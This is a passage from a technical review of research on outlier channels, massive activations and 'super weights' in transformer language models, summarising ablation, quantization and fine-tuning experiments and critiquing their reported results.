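The effect depends on more than the size of the removed parameters. Removing the 24 largest biases in BERT-base and their gains, regardless of channel, raised the loss to 3.42. Removing the same number of bias-gain pairs from channels 308 and 381 raised it to 4.53. Removing the two channels in only the last layer did little harm, but the damage grew as the removal extended to earlier layers. The model evidently depends on large values appearing in the same channels at many depths.

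The effect was weaker or less consistent in other models. Removing two channels raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. In GPT-2, which generates text from left to right like Llama, removing one channel raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, though removing six increased perplexity more than 300-fold. The GPT-2 experiment also involved far more weights, about 185,000 per channel. GPT-2 normalises before each block, so the team had to zero the row that writes to the channel in each layer's last feed-forward matrix.

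The damage also depended on whether the channels were removed before or after fine-tuning. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing both channels after fine-tuning lowered BERT-base's 84.1% accuracy by 27.9 points, while removing them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.4 points. BERT can therefore learn the task without these channels, but comes to depend on them if they are present during fine-tuning. The recovery is weaker evidence about language ability in general, because even a BERT with random initial weights learns such tests fairly well.

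### Token frequency and attention

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuned copies of BERT-base in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022). Removing the outlier channels reduced accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 58.4% on average, while removing random pairs of channels again had no effect.

They also found that, in both BERT and RoBERTa, a token's values in these channels correlated with how often it occurred in the training text, much more than its values in random channels did. For channel 381, the correlation was strongest in the middle layers, which is also where removing the channel did the most damage. For channel 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but removing the channel damaged word prediction most in layers near the end. *Outlier Suppression* (2022) describes the same two channels as having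 large values for almost all tokens, and even larger ones for punctuation, common words such as "the", and the markers that BERT adds at the beginning and end of its input.

Those markers attract much of BERT's attention. They appear as vertical bars in an attention map, where each column shows how much attention one token receives. The bars vanished when Puccetti and colleagues removed the two channels. The team hypothesizes that large values in these channels help attention heads find a few very common tokens with little meaning of their own, and that the model fails partly because the heads can no longer find them.

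To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same initial weights on different versions of the text:

| Training text | Accuracy on MNLI | After removing the most damaging outlier channel |
|---|---|---|
| A separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About ten times fewer separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| A separator after every sentence, many common words replaced with random rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

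Flattening the frequencies of ordinary words almost eliminated the effect. It also made the text partly nonsensical and the model worse, and the team acknowledges that this may partly explain the weaker effect. The separator result fits the hypothesis less well. With fewer separators, the model developed only one damaging channel instead of two, but removing it did more harm than removing either channel in the first model. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with a single outlier channel relies on it more heavily.

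Models trained on other kinds of data partly support the frequency explanation. The team found no outlier channels in a protein model or an audio model, which have vocabularies of only 30–40 tokens. But an image model did have them, and removing two lowered its accuracy on a 100-class test from 92.5% to 84.9%. Images have no word frequencies, so skewed word counts can't be the only cause.

### Outlier features in larger models

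Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found the same kind of channel in larger models while trying to store the models' numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. A common 8-bit format divides the range from zero to a vector's largest value into 127 equal steps. If the largest value is 2.11, a step is about 0.017. If one channel holds 67, a step is 0.53, and every value below about 0.26 rounds to zero. Rounding this way raised the perplexity of a model with 13 billion parameters from 12.45 to 16.48. Keeping the outlier channels, about 0.1% of all channels, in 16 bits brought it back to 12.45.

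Dettmers and colleagues count a channel as an outlier feature if it meets three conditions:

- Its values reach a magnitude of at least 6.
- They do so in at least 25% of the layers.
- They do so for at least 6% of the token positions.

The thresholds are practical choices. The loss from 8-bit rounding disappeared when the team kept 16-bit precision for every channel with values of 6 or more. The other two thresholds leave exactly one outlier feature in the smallest model (125 million parameters).

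In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, or about 73 per token, all in the same six channels. Zeroing the outlier channels, at most seven per model, raised perplexity by 600–1,000% and reduced the average share of attention on the most attended token from about 40% to about 20%. Zeroing seven random channels raised perplexity by 0.1%.

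An increase of 600–1,000% means perplexity became 7 to 11 times as high. This is severe damage, but far less than the roughly 200-fold increase from removing one weight from Llama-7B. The experiment used only zero-ablation, and these channels are almost always strongly positive or strongly negative, so part of the damage may come from setting them to a value they rarely take.

### Sudden or gradual emergence

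Dettmers and colleagues studied ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. The share of layers affected by outliers jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the share of token positions affected jumped from 35% to 75%. But both shares followed a smooth exponential curve when plotted against perplexity on web text. The number of outlier features also rose steadily as perplexity fell, but it did not rise steadily with model size.

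The smooth curve is the more convincing description. The ten models came from three organisations, and the jump falls between EleutherAI's GPT-J and a Meta model with only 0.7 billion more parameters. These two models also differ in training data and design, so comparing them can't show that the extra parameters caused the jump.

In *LLM.int8() and Emergent Features*, a blog post he called more speculative than the paper, Dettmers (2022) argued from the jump that models on either side of 6.7 billion parameters work differently, and that researchers should not generalise from one group to the other. Above the threshold, he wrote, the share of weights that pruning can remove without severe damage shrinks from 30% to well below 5%. If this were true, large models would be sensitive to weight pruning as well as to the removal of outlier features. But SparseGPT later removed half the weights of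 OPT-175B without harming it, so Dettmers's estimate may reflect the limits of magnitude pruning more than a property of large models.

Later training experiments are also evidence against a fixed size threshold for outlier features. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) found that outlier channels depend on the optimisation settings used in training and are not an inherent product of scale. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a model with altered transformer blocks and 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed threshold. Its activations stayed evenly spread across channels throughout training, and it reached the same loss as a standard model.

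*Outlier features*, an informal replication by the blogger arb8020, applied the 2022 criteria to five newer models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The average outlier affected 30–35% of the layers at every size, with no jump near 7 billion parameters and no relation to perplexity. This is weak evidence against the original curve, because an average over all outliers could hide a few channels that span every layer.

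### Outlier features and massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguish outlier features, which are whole channels, from massive activations, which are single values. They also checked whether the two occur in the same channels. To identify outlier features, they applied the criteria from *LLM.int8()* to Llama 2 and required a channel to meet them on more than 90 of 100 texts.

| Model | Outlier features | Channels with massive activations | Overlap |
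|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 1415 and 2533 | none |
| Llama 2 13B | 25 | 2100 and 4743 | none |

The separation does not hold in every model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token in Qwen3-235B has values above 1,000 in channels 1806 and 1423. Channel 1423 is also unusually large for most other tokens, so zeroing it would remove both kinds of outlier at once. Dettmers and colleagues may have done this in some of the models they tested, since their criteria do not exclude such channels. The BERT channels are also hard to classify, because they are large for almost all tokens but largest for a few special ones. Qiu and colleagues consider them mostly equivalent to massive activations.

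Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, have outlier features but no massive activations. Both use modified attention blocks that reduce the need for attention sinks, the tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. The largest value in Qwen3-Next's residual stream is only 38.5, but channel 1572 still has larger values than any other channel across many tokens.

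Terms vary between papers, which makes results easy to confuse. Qiu and colleagues call outlier features "residual sinks". *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the massive activations in channels 1415 and 2533 of Llama 2 7B "systematic outliers".

### What the outlier channels compute

Some outlier channels push the model towards predicting common words. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each model had between 4 and 38 channels whose typical value ranked among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer. Most of these channels are not outliers in earlier layers, so they differ from the features that Dettmers and colleagues traced through the whole network.

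Setting the 36 outlier channels of Pythia-12B to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing 38 channels lowered it from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Without its outlier channels, Pythia predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only the outlier channels left, it predicted 195, and "the" made up about 30% of its predictions.

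The final matrix of the model explains why. The score of token $v$ is a sum over channels, which splits into a part from the outlier channels $O$ and a part from the rest:

$$\text{score}_v = \sum_{j\in O} U_{vj}h_j + \sum_{j\notin O} U_{vj}h_j.$$

Here $h_j$ is the value in channel $j$, and $U_{vj}$ is the matrix entry that links that channel to token $v$. In Pythia, the outlier part adds about 5 to the score of "the", even in contexts where the model predicts "States". This multiplies the odds of "the" by about 150 relative to a token that gets no boost. The outlier channels thus supply a nearly constant preference for common words, which the other 5,084 channels have to outweigh whenever a rarer word fits the context better.

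Macocco and colleagues found this pattern in five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier channels hardly affected accuracy. In Stable LM 12B, removing them lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2%, but the channels did not favor common words.

The result is the opposite of what Puccetti and colleagues saw in BERT, which predicted more common words after they removed its outlier channels. The two teams studied different kinds of model and selected channels differently. Puccetti and colleagues also removed the channels from every layer, which disrupted attention, and a badly damaged model may predict common words by default.

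Qiu and colleagues propose another function for channels that are large throughout the network, which is to control the size of a token's other channels through RMSNorm. Let $r$ be the outlier's size as a fraction of the length of the whole vector. If the learned gain is $\epsilon$ in the outlier channel and 1 elsewhere, the root mean square after normalisation is

$$\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

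With $r = 0.95$ and a tiny $\epsilon$, this is about 0.31. Without the outlier it would be 1, so zeroing the channel would make the input to the next block more than three times as large. The measured gains fit this account. In one of the team's models, most gains are close to 1, but the gain in the outlier channel drops as low as 0.004, so the outlier affects the normalisation but contributes very little to the result.

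The team tested the idea by training models with 2 billion parameters. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that treats each channel separately reduced the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73, but raised the final loss from 1.964 to 2.216. Capping activations at 100 made training fail. But after a learned gate in the attention blocks had reduced the massive activations, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. The massive activations seem to account for most of the instability, while the outlier features seem to improve performance slightly.

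A model can also do without most of this mechanism if it has another way to rescale its channels. When Qiu and colleagues added a small learned gate after each RMSNorm, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss fell slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. They did not investigate why rescaling helps training.

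## Super weights: single parameters whose removal breaks a model

Zeroing a single parameter is enough to break Llama-7B, whereas removing an outlier channel means zeroing many. Yu and colleagues at Apple and the University of Notre Dame call this parameter a super weight, meaning one whose removal, alone or with a few others like it, makes a language model collapse. None of the models they list has more than six super weights.

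### How to find a super weight

To find a candidate, the method of Yu and colleagues needs only one forward pass, a single run of the model on a short prompt. It looks for two spikes at the same down-projection. One unit going into the matrix is extremely large, and so is one channel coming out. The output in channel $j$ for token $t$ is a sum over all units $k$, and if one unit and the weight it meets are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates the sum:

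$$y_{t,j} = \sum_{k} W_{jk}\, s_{t,k} \approx W_{jk^*}\, s_{t,k^*}.$$

The input spike gives the index $k^*$, the output spike gives $j$, and together they pick out one weight. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on one prompt and record, for every layer, the largest value that enters the down-projection and the largest value that leaves it.
2. Find a layer with a spike in both.
3. Note the unit where the input spikes, which is the weight's column, and the channel where the output spikes, which is its row.
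4. Set the weight in that row and column to zero.
5. Run the model again and repeat until the largest activations have shrunk greatly.

In Llama-7B, the input to the down-projection matrix has a large spike only in layer 2, at unit 7,003. The matrix's output spikes at channel 3,968, so the super weight is entry [3968, 7003]. The code numbers layers from zero, so layer 2 is the third of the model's 32.

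One product can dominate a sum of 11,008. In a hypothetical example, an input of 500 and a weight of 2 contribute 1,000 to the channel, while the other 11,007 products, at about 0.01 each with random signs, typically add up to about 1. Llama-7B is less extreme, since a quarter of its huge activation remains after the weight is removed.

Yu and colleagues do not specify how large a spike has to be. Their released code checks for values above 50 at both the input and the output, according to a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025). *Float8@2bits* (2026) describes a compression method that treats layers with super weights separately. Its developers set the threshold by hand for each model family, using 50 for the first Llama models and Llama 3.1 8B, and 200 for Qwen3.

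A spike on one prompt can also be misleading. Wesel tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. Some spikes appeared with the code's demonstration prompt, a sentence about Apple, but disappeared when he averaged over 100 prompts on varied subjects.

The spikes are more stable in OLMo-1B, an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Nine weights produced the largest spikes in every passage, and 58 did so at least once. The nine are spread over layers 1 to 12, while Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, both in layer 1. A reliable spike therefore doesn't prove that the model depends on a weight, and removing the weight is still the deciding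 test.

### Where super weights are

Yu and colleagues published the coordinates of 21 super weights in nine models, all of them in down-projections:

| Model | Super weights | Layers | Channels they write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 2 | 3968 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2 | 2231 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 3 and 10 | 5633 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 2533 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 4743 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 | 2070 |
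| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1 | 1764 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7 and 24 | 269 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2 and 4 | 525, 1113 and 1693 |

Within each model except Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, all the super weights write to the same channel. Phi-3-mini has six super weights, which connect two units, one in each of two layers, to the same three channels. The paper states that super weights are always in an early layer, but one of OLMo-7B's is in layer 24 of 32. A later summary by Apple words this more carefully as "typically in an early layer".

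Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found the massive activations of the two Llama 2 models in channels that include 2533 and 4743. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the large activations of Llama 2 through the weights to unit 7890 and channel 2533, the same coordinates that Yu and colleagues give for the 7B model.

Fine-tuning does not seem to move super weights. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in the instruction-tuned models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat as in their base models. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two super weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model descended from Llama 2 7B that answers questions about images. One is at the coordinates known from Llama 2, and the other connects the same unit to channel 1415, the other channel with massive activations. After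 the researchers removed both, the model answered a question about a baseball player's number with a string of repeated word fragments.

The rows of the gate and up projections that produce the input spike can be just as critical. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) zeroed five rows of each matrix in one early layer of Llama 3 8B, which raised perplexity from 5.75 to 105. Zeroing all the other rows of both matrices instead raised it only to 10.

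### What happens to Llama-7B without its super weight

Llama-7B normally continues the prompt "My favorite condiment is" with "mustard" and a remark about the taste, but without the super weight it produces a jumble of punctuation and characters from several scripts. Yu and colleagues measured the damage under four conditions. Accuracy is the average over seven tests, and C4 is a collection of ordinary web text.

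| Condition | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.11% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 largest other weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight removed, its activation restored | 50.09% | 721 | 476 |

Removing the super weight lowers accuracy by 35 points, while removing the 7,000 other weights lowers it by less than one. Guessing would average about 29% on these tests, and the damaged model keeps about a sixth of its original margin above that, so the paper is nearly right to describe the result as guessing.

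The last row shows a test of whether the super weight matters only because it creates a massive activation. If so, restoring the activation should repair the model. Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight and then restored the activation's original value at the layer where it first appears. By their calculation, this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. They report an accuracy of 49.94% after the restoration in their text, but the seven scores in their table average 50.09%.

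More than half of the loss therefore has some other cause. Removing the weight also changes channel 3,968 at tokens that have no massive activation, and restoring the activation does not reverse those changes. The restoration may also have been incomplete, because the experiment treats the activation as a single number, while the closely related Llama 2 7B can have up to four massive activations in one text.

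The recovery may be smaller than 42%. The repaired model's scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande match the original's to two decimal places, but it scores 12.8% on LAMBADA, where the original scores 73.5%. A model with a perplexity of 721 is unlikely to match the original so exactly, so the HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores may be a copying error. On the other five tests, the repaired model recovers about 31% of the drop in score. The recovery is 10% when measured by average loss per token on WikiText-2.

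Yu and colleagues also checked whether the collapse comes from losing attention sinks. The sinks remained after the researchers removed the super weight, even though the model no longer produced good text.

### The shift towards common words

The damaged model assigns more probability to stopwords, which are very common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. Yu and colleagues averaged its predictions over 500 prompts from LAMBADA. Without the super weight, Llama-7B gave "the" about twice its usual probability, the full stop about five times and the comma about ten times. Other words became two to three times less likely. Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B changed in a similar way.

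For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", with 9.0% probability.

Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords. Removing a super weight does make stopwords more likely, but suppressing them may not be its specific function. A badly damaged model may favour common words by default, as BERT may have done without its outlier channels. The low probability of 9.0% for "the" fits this explanation, because it shows that the model has become unsure rather than strongly preferring that word. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to compare the model with one damaged equally badly in another way.

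### Making the super weight larger

Since removing the super weight does so much harm, Yu and colleagues also tried multiplying it by factors of up to 3. The best factor for each model raised average accuracy slightly:

| Model | Original | Best scaling of the super weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 70.12% | 70.51% |
| Llama-13B | 72.39% | 72.49% |
| Llama-30B | 75.27% | 75.33% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.05% | 74.09% |

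These gains are too small to mean much, especially as the team chose each factor by its score on the same tests. The more interesting result is that the weight must be large, but its exact value matters little. Llama-7B's average accuracy varies by little more than one point when the weight is between about half and three times its original value, but falls by half when the weight is set to zero.

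Experiments on quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, provide separate evidence that these outliers matter. Two earlier methods, AWQ and SqueezeLLM, protect important weights from rounding error. Yu and colleagues found that AWQ enlarges Llama-7B's super weight 12-fold before rounding it, and that the weights SqueezeLLM keeps at higher precision always include the super weights.

The team also found that storing weights and activations in 8 bits raised OLMo-7B's perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70, and that keeping only the one massive activation in 16 bits lowered it to 7.80. In Llama 2 7B, 8-bit storage raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, and the same exception lowered it only to 5.57.

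### The 2026 replication

In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues at Amazon Web Services repeated the removal experiment on ten models. For five, they used coordinates that they attribute to Yu and colleagues, although the original paper's table does not list the three weights for Llama 3 8B. For the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights they found. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, mostly with four options.

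| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen by published coordinates** | | | |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| **Chosen by size** | | | |
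| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The upper half of the table confirms the original finding. All five models collapse after losing between one and six weights.

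After super weight removal, OLMo-7B still answers most multiple-choice questions correctly, even though its perplexity is more than 4,000 times as high. On ARC-Easy, it keeps nearly three quarters of its margin above chance. This is possible because the right option only has to be more likely than the others, even if the model assigns all of them extremely low probabilities. Wesel offers the same explanation for a mixture-of-experts model that wrote nonsense but still scored above chance.

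Subramanian and colleagues argue that OLMo-7B lost less accuracy than OLMo-1B because it has greater capacity. This explanation is unconvincing because Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B are about as large as OLMo-7B, yet their accuracy fell to chance. Another possible reason is that the team zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude from the lower half of the table that the collapse "does not universally apply to all LLMs". The experiment cannot support such a broad claim, because it shows only that a weight's size does not reveal whether it is a super weight. The largest weights in Qwen2.5 1.5B reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet Qwen2.5 works without them. Removing 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B had already suggested that size does not identify super weights. The appendix of the 2026 paper more carefully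 limits the conclusion to weights chosen by size.

At least one of the five models, Llama 3.2 1B, does have super weights. Su and colleagues looked for spikes in it and found four critical weights in layer 1, all connected to unit 1417. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that the same unit dominates the spike. When Su and colleagues removed the four weights and asked the model to solve $3x + 7 = 25$, it repeated meaningless syllables. When they removed weights at random instead, it solved the equation as before. They reported sample answers but no perplexities for this model, so the size of the damage is unknown. Subramanian and colleagues had zeroed the wrong weights in this model, and their test leaves open whether the other four models have super weights.

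### Training only the most important weights

If a few weights matter so much, adjusting only those might be an efficient way to teach a model a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. They trained only the selected weights, making three passes through 2,251 questions from ARC-Easy, and then tested the models on 2,376 other questions.

| What the team trained | Number of trained parameters | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
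|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% | 73.3% |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| 4,096 "super weights" and their neighbours in the matrix | about 37,000 | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| Random weights in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.2% | – |
| Low-rank update of the down-projections | 1.3 million | 68.8% | – |

Training only the selected weights reduced both models' accuracy to chance. The loss on the training questions fell, while perplexity on other text rose sharply. The last two rows are controls. Training the same number of random weights in the same matrices improved accuracy, so the failure does not come from training so few weights. The low-rank update (LoRA) adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each large one, which changes all its entries together. It improved accuracy further, so the down-projections can be trained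 without breaking the model.

The control with random weights is a single run on one model, so its gain of 3.5 points could be partly luck. Elsewhere in the paper, LoRA on the attention matrices of OLMo-1B scores 66.9% in one comparison and averages 62.9% over ten seeds in another, a difference of 4 points. The gap between 64.2% with random weights and 26.3% with the selected ones is much less likely to be due to chance.

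It is less clear which weights were selected. Yu and colleagues list two super weights for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, so a set of 100 or 4,096 must consist almost entirely of other weights. The 2026 paper's methods section describes selecting weights by size, but its limitations section refers to the coordinates found from activation spikes. Only 58 weights produced a leading spike in any of the 1,000 passages, so selection by size is more plausible. If so, the experiment shows that training only the largest weights ruins these two models, but it does not separate the effect of the few super weights from that of the thousands of other large weights.

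Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes the failure, in which a large weight produces a large activation, a large gradient and so a large change to the weight. They do not claim to prove this. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with another argument in the paper, that optimisers such as AdamW, which the team used, make smaller changes to super weights because the loss curves steeply there.

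Other results suggest that important weights are a poor choice for fine-tuning, although training them does not always cause a collapse. Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026), in *Super-Tuning*, trained small sets of weights on arithmetic problems, also with a single seed. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 12.6% on six tests before training. Training the smallest weights raised this to 59.3%, random weights to 54.1% and the weights with the largest gradients to 45.8%. In Llama 3 8B, the three choices scored within three points of each other. Ilin and colleagues suggest that changing important weights is risky because they preserve what the model has already learned.

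Other weights can also be trained to take over a super weight's function. *Superweight Surgery*, a blog post by an independent researcher, reports that zeroing one of OLMo-1B's two super weights raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then trained an adjustment to the 8,192 weights in the same row of the matrix, using the intact model's predictions as the target and keeping everything else frozen. After 400 steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, reversing about 93% of the increase in loss.

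The adjustment learned in training pointed in a very different direction from the original row, with a cosine similarity of about 0.13, and was nearly three times as long, so training did not simply restore the missing weight. Keeping only the adjustment's 16 largest entries made the model significantly worse again, which shows that the repair depended on many weights.

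## How one weight comes to matter to the whole network

A super weight connects one unit to one channel in one layer, usually an early one. Removing it still spoils the predictions for a whole text, so its effect must reach later layers and other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces such a route in Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward block writes a massive activation into the residual stream of the first token, where it stays through most of the layers. RMSNorm then turns that token into nearly the same vector for every text, and attention heads use this vector as a sink. Blocks near the end of the network cancel the massive activation.

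### The early block as an amplifier

For a single unit $i$ of a SwiGLU block and a normalised input $\mathbf{x}$, the computation is

$$s_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_i^\top \mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_i^\top \mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ are the unit's rows in the gate and up-projections. Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences of web text through Llama 2 7B and found that SiLU barely alters the gate values of tokens that are about to receive a massive activation. For these tokens it can be left out, and the block's output in channel $k$ becomes

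$$y_k \approx \sum_i W_{ki}\,(\mathbf{g}_i^\top\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{u}_i^\top\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^\top U_k\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{ki}\,\mathbf{g}_i\mathbf{u}_i^\top.$$

The output is a quadratic function of the input. Only the symmetric part of $U_k$ affects it, $S_k = \frac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$, and this matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $\mathbf{v}_j$ of length 1 with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$:

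$$y_k \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\,(\mathbf{v}_j^\top\mathbf{x})^2.$$

In most channels, no eigenvalue stands out. In the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is far larger than the others, so a single direction $\mathbf{v}_\star$ determines the output. RMSNorm gives $\mathbf{x}$ a squared length of $d$, the number of channels, if the learned gains count as part of the next matrix. With $\theta$ as the angle between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{v}_\star$,

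$$y_k \approx \lambda_\star\,(\mathbf{v}_\star^\top\mathbf{x})^2 = \lambda_\star\, d\,\cos^2\theta.$$

The paper prints the last step as $\lambda_\star\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, omitting the square that appears in the line before it. The square makes the block very selective. In Llama 2 7B, $d$ is 4,096, and a token pointing in a random direction has an average $\cos^2\theta$ of 1/4,096, which gives an output of about $\lambda_\star$. A perfectly aligned token produces 4,096 times as much. A token pointing the opposite way produces almost nothing, because its gate value is negative and SiLU suppresses it.

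The super weight is a factor in this eigenvalue. Suppose that one unit dominates the sum for channel $k$. Then $S_k$ has only two eigenvalues that can differ from zero:

$$\tfrac12 W_{ki}\left(\mathbf{g}_i^\top\mathbf{u}_i \pm \lVert\mathbf{g}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{u}_i\rVert\right).$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the gate and up-projection rows of such a unit are nearly parallel, so one eigenvalue is close to zero and the other is close to $W_{ki}\lVert\mathbf{g}_i\rVert\lVert\mathbf{u}_i\rVert$. Setting the super weight $W_{ki}$ to zero removes the amplification in channel $k$. Setting either row to zero removes it in every channel the unit writes to, which fits Oh and colleagues' finding that a few rows of the gate and up-projections are just as critical as the super weight.

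In Llama 2 7B, the unit is number 7,890 in the second layer. An and colleagues found that it has unusually large weights to channels 1415 and 2533, so the activations in those channels should scale together. Measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues agree with this. Over 100 texts, the two largest activations averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Both standard deviations are 5.5% of the mean's magnitude, as expected if both activations are fixed multiples of the same unit's output.

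### Why the first token

The amplifier needs a token that points along $\mathbf{v}_\star$, and the first token almost always does. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested seven models by placing each token in the model's vocabulary at the start of a text. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens produced a massive activation there, and the share was above 98% in all seven models. The tokens that did not were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values. Tokens that produced a massive activation at the start rarely did so in later positions.

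The attention block causes this. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so each head puts all its attention on that token and returns the token's value vector. For the first token, the attention block therefore reduces to one matrix that is the same for every text. This means training can produce a single linear map that turns almost any first token towards $\mathbf{v}_\star$.

Periods and newlines reach the same direction in a similar way. Their embeddings are large in the channels where RMSNorm has large gains, so they enter the first attention blocks with unusually large values. In many heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, as if they were at the start of the text. This alone does not explain why only the first period or newline in a text gets a massive activation in Llama 2 7B.

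Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that the first token is a useful place to store a constant because every later token can attend to it. They suggest that a period is also useful because it carries little meaning of its own, so overwriting its representation loses little information.

### A number that lasts for thirty layers

In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer adds the massive activation to the residual stream in one step, and intermediate blocks contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the same channels. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer, after which the token's representation keeps a stable direction.

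Near the end of the network, other blocks write values similar in size to the massive activations and opposite in sign. In Llama 2 7B, most of this happens in the feed-forward block of layer 31 out of 32, where An and colleagues found large weights from a different unit, 7,006, to the same channels, 1415 and 2533. In Qwen3 8B, the massive activations appear in the seventh of 36 layers and disappear in the last two.

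In the layers between, RMSNorm determines what the attention and feed-forward blocks receive. Take a token with 4,096 channels, one at 2,500 and the rest at 0.2:

| Residual stream | Root mean square | Large channel after RMSNorm | Other channels after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activation of 2,500 | 39 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Massive activation set to zero | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Massive activation cut by 75% | 9.8 | 64 | 0.02 |

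When a token has the massive activation, the other 4,095 channels together make up only about 0.003% of its vector's squared length, so the next block receives almost identical vectors even from tokens that differ in all of those channels. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of tokens with massive activations point in various directions before the second layer's feed-forward block and in nearly the same direction after it.

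Setting the massive activation to zero makes the ordinary channels about 200 times larger. The later layers never received such an input from the first token during training.

The last row of the table is relevant to Llama-7B, where the massive activation shrank by 75% after Yu and colleagues removed the super weight. RMSNorm divides a vector by its overall size, so the remaining quarter would still dominate the token, and the normalized vector would be almost the same. This may be why the attention sinks persisted after the removal. It also means that losing the constant vector can't be assumed to have caused that collapse.

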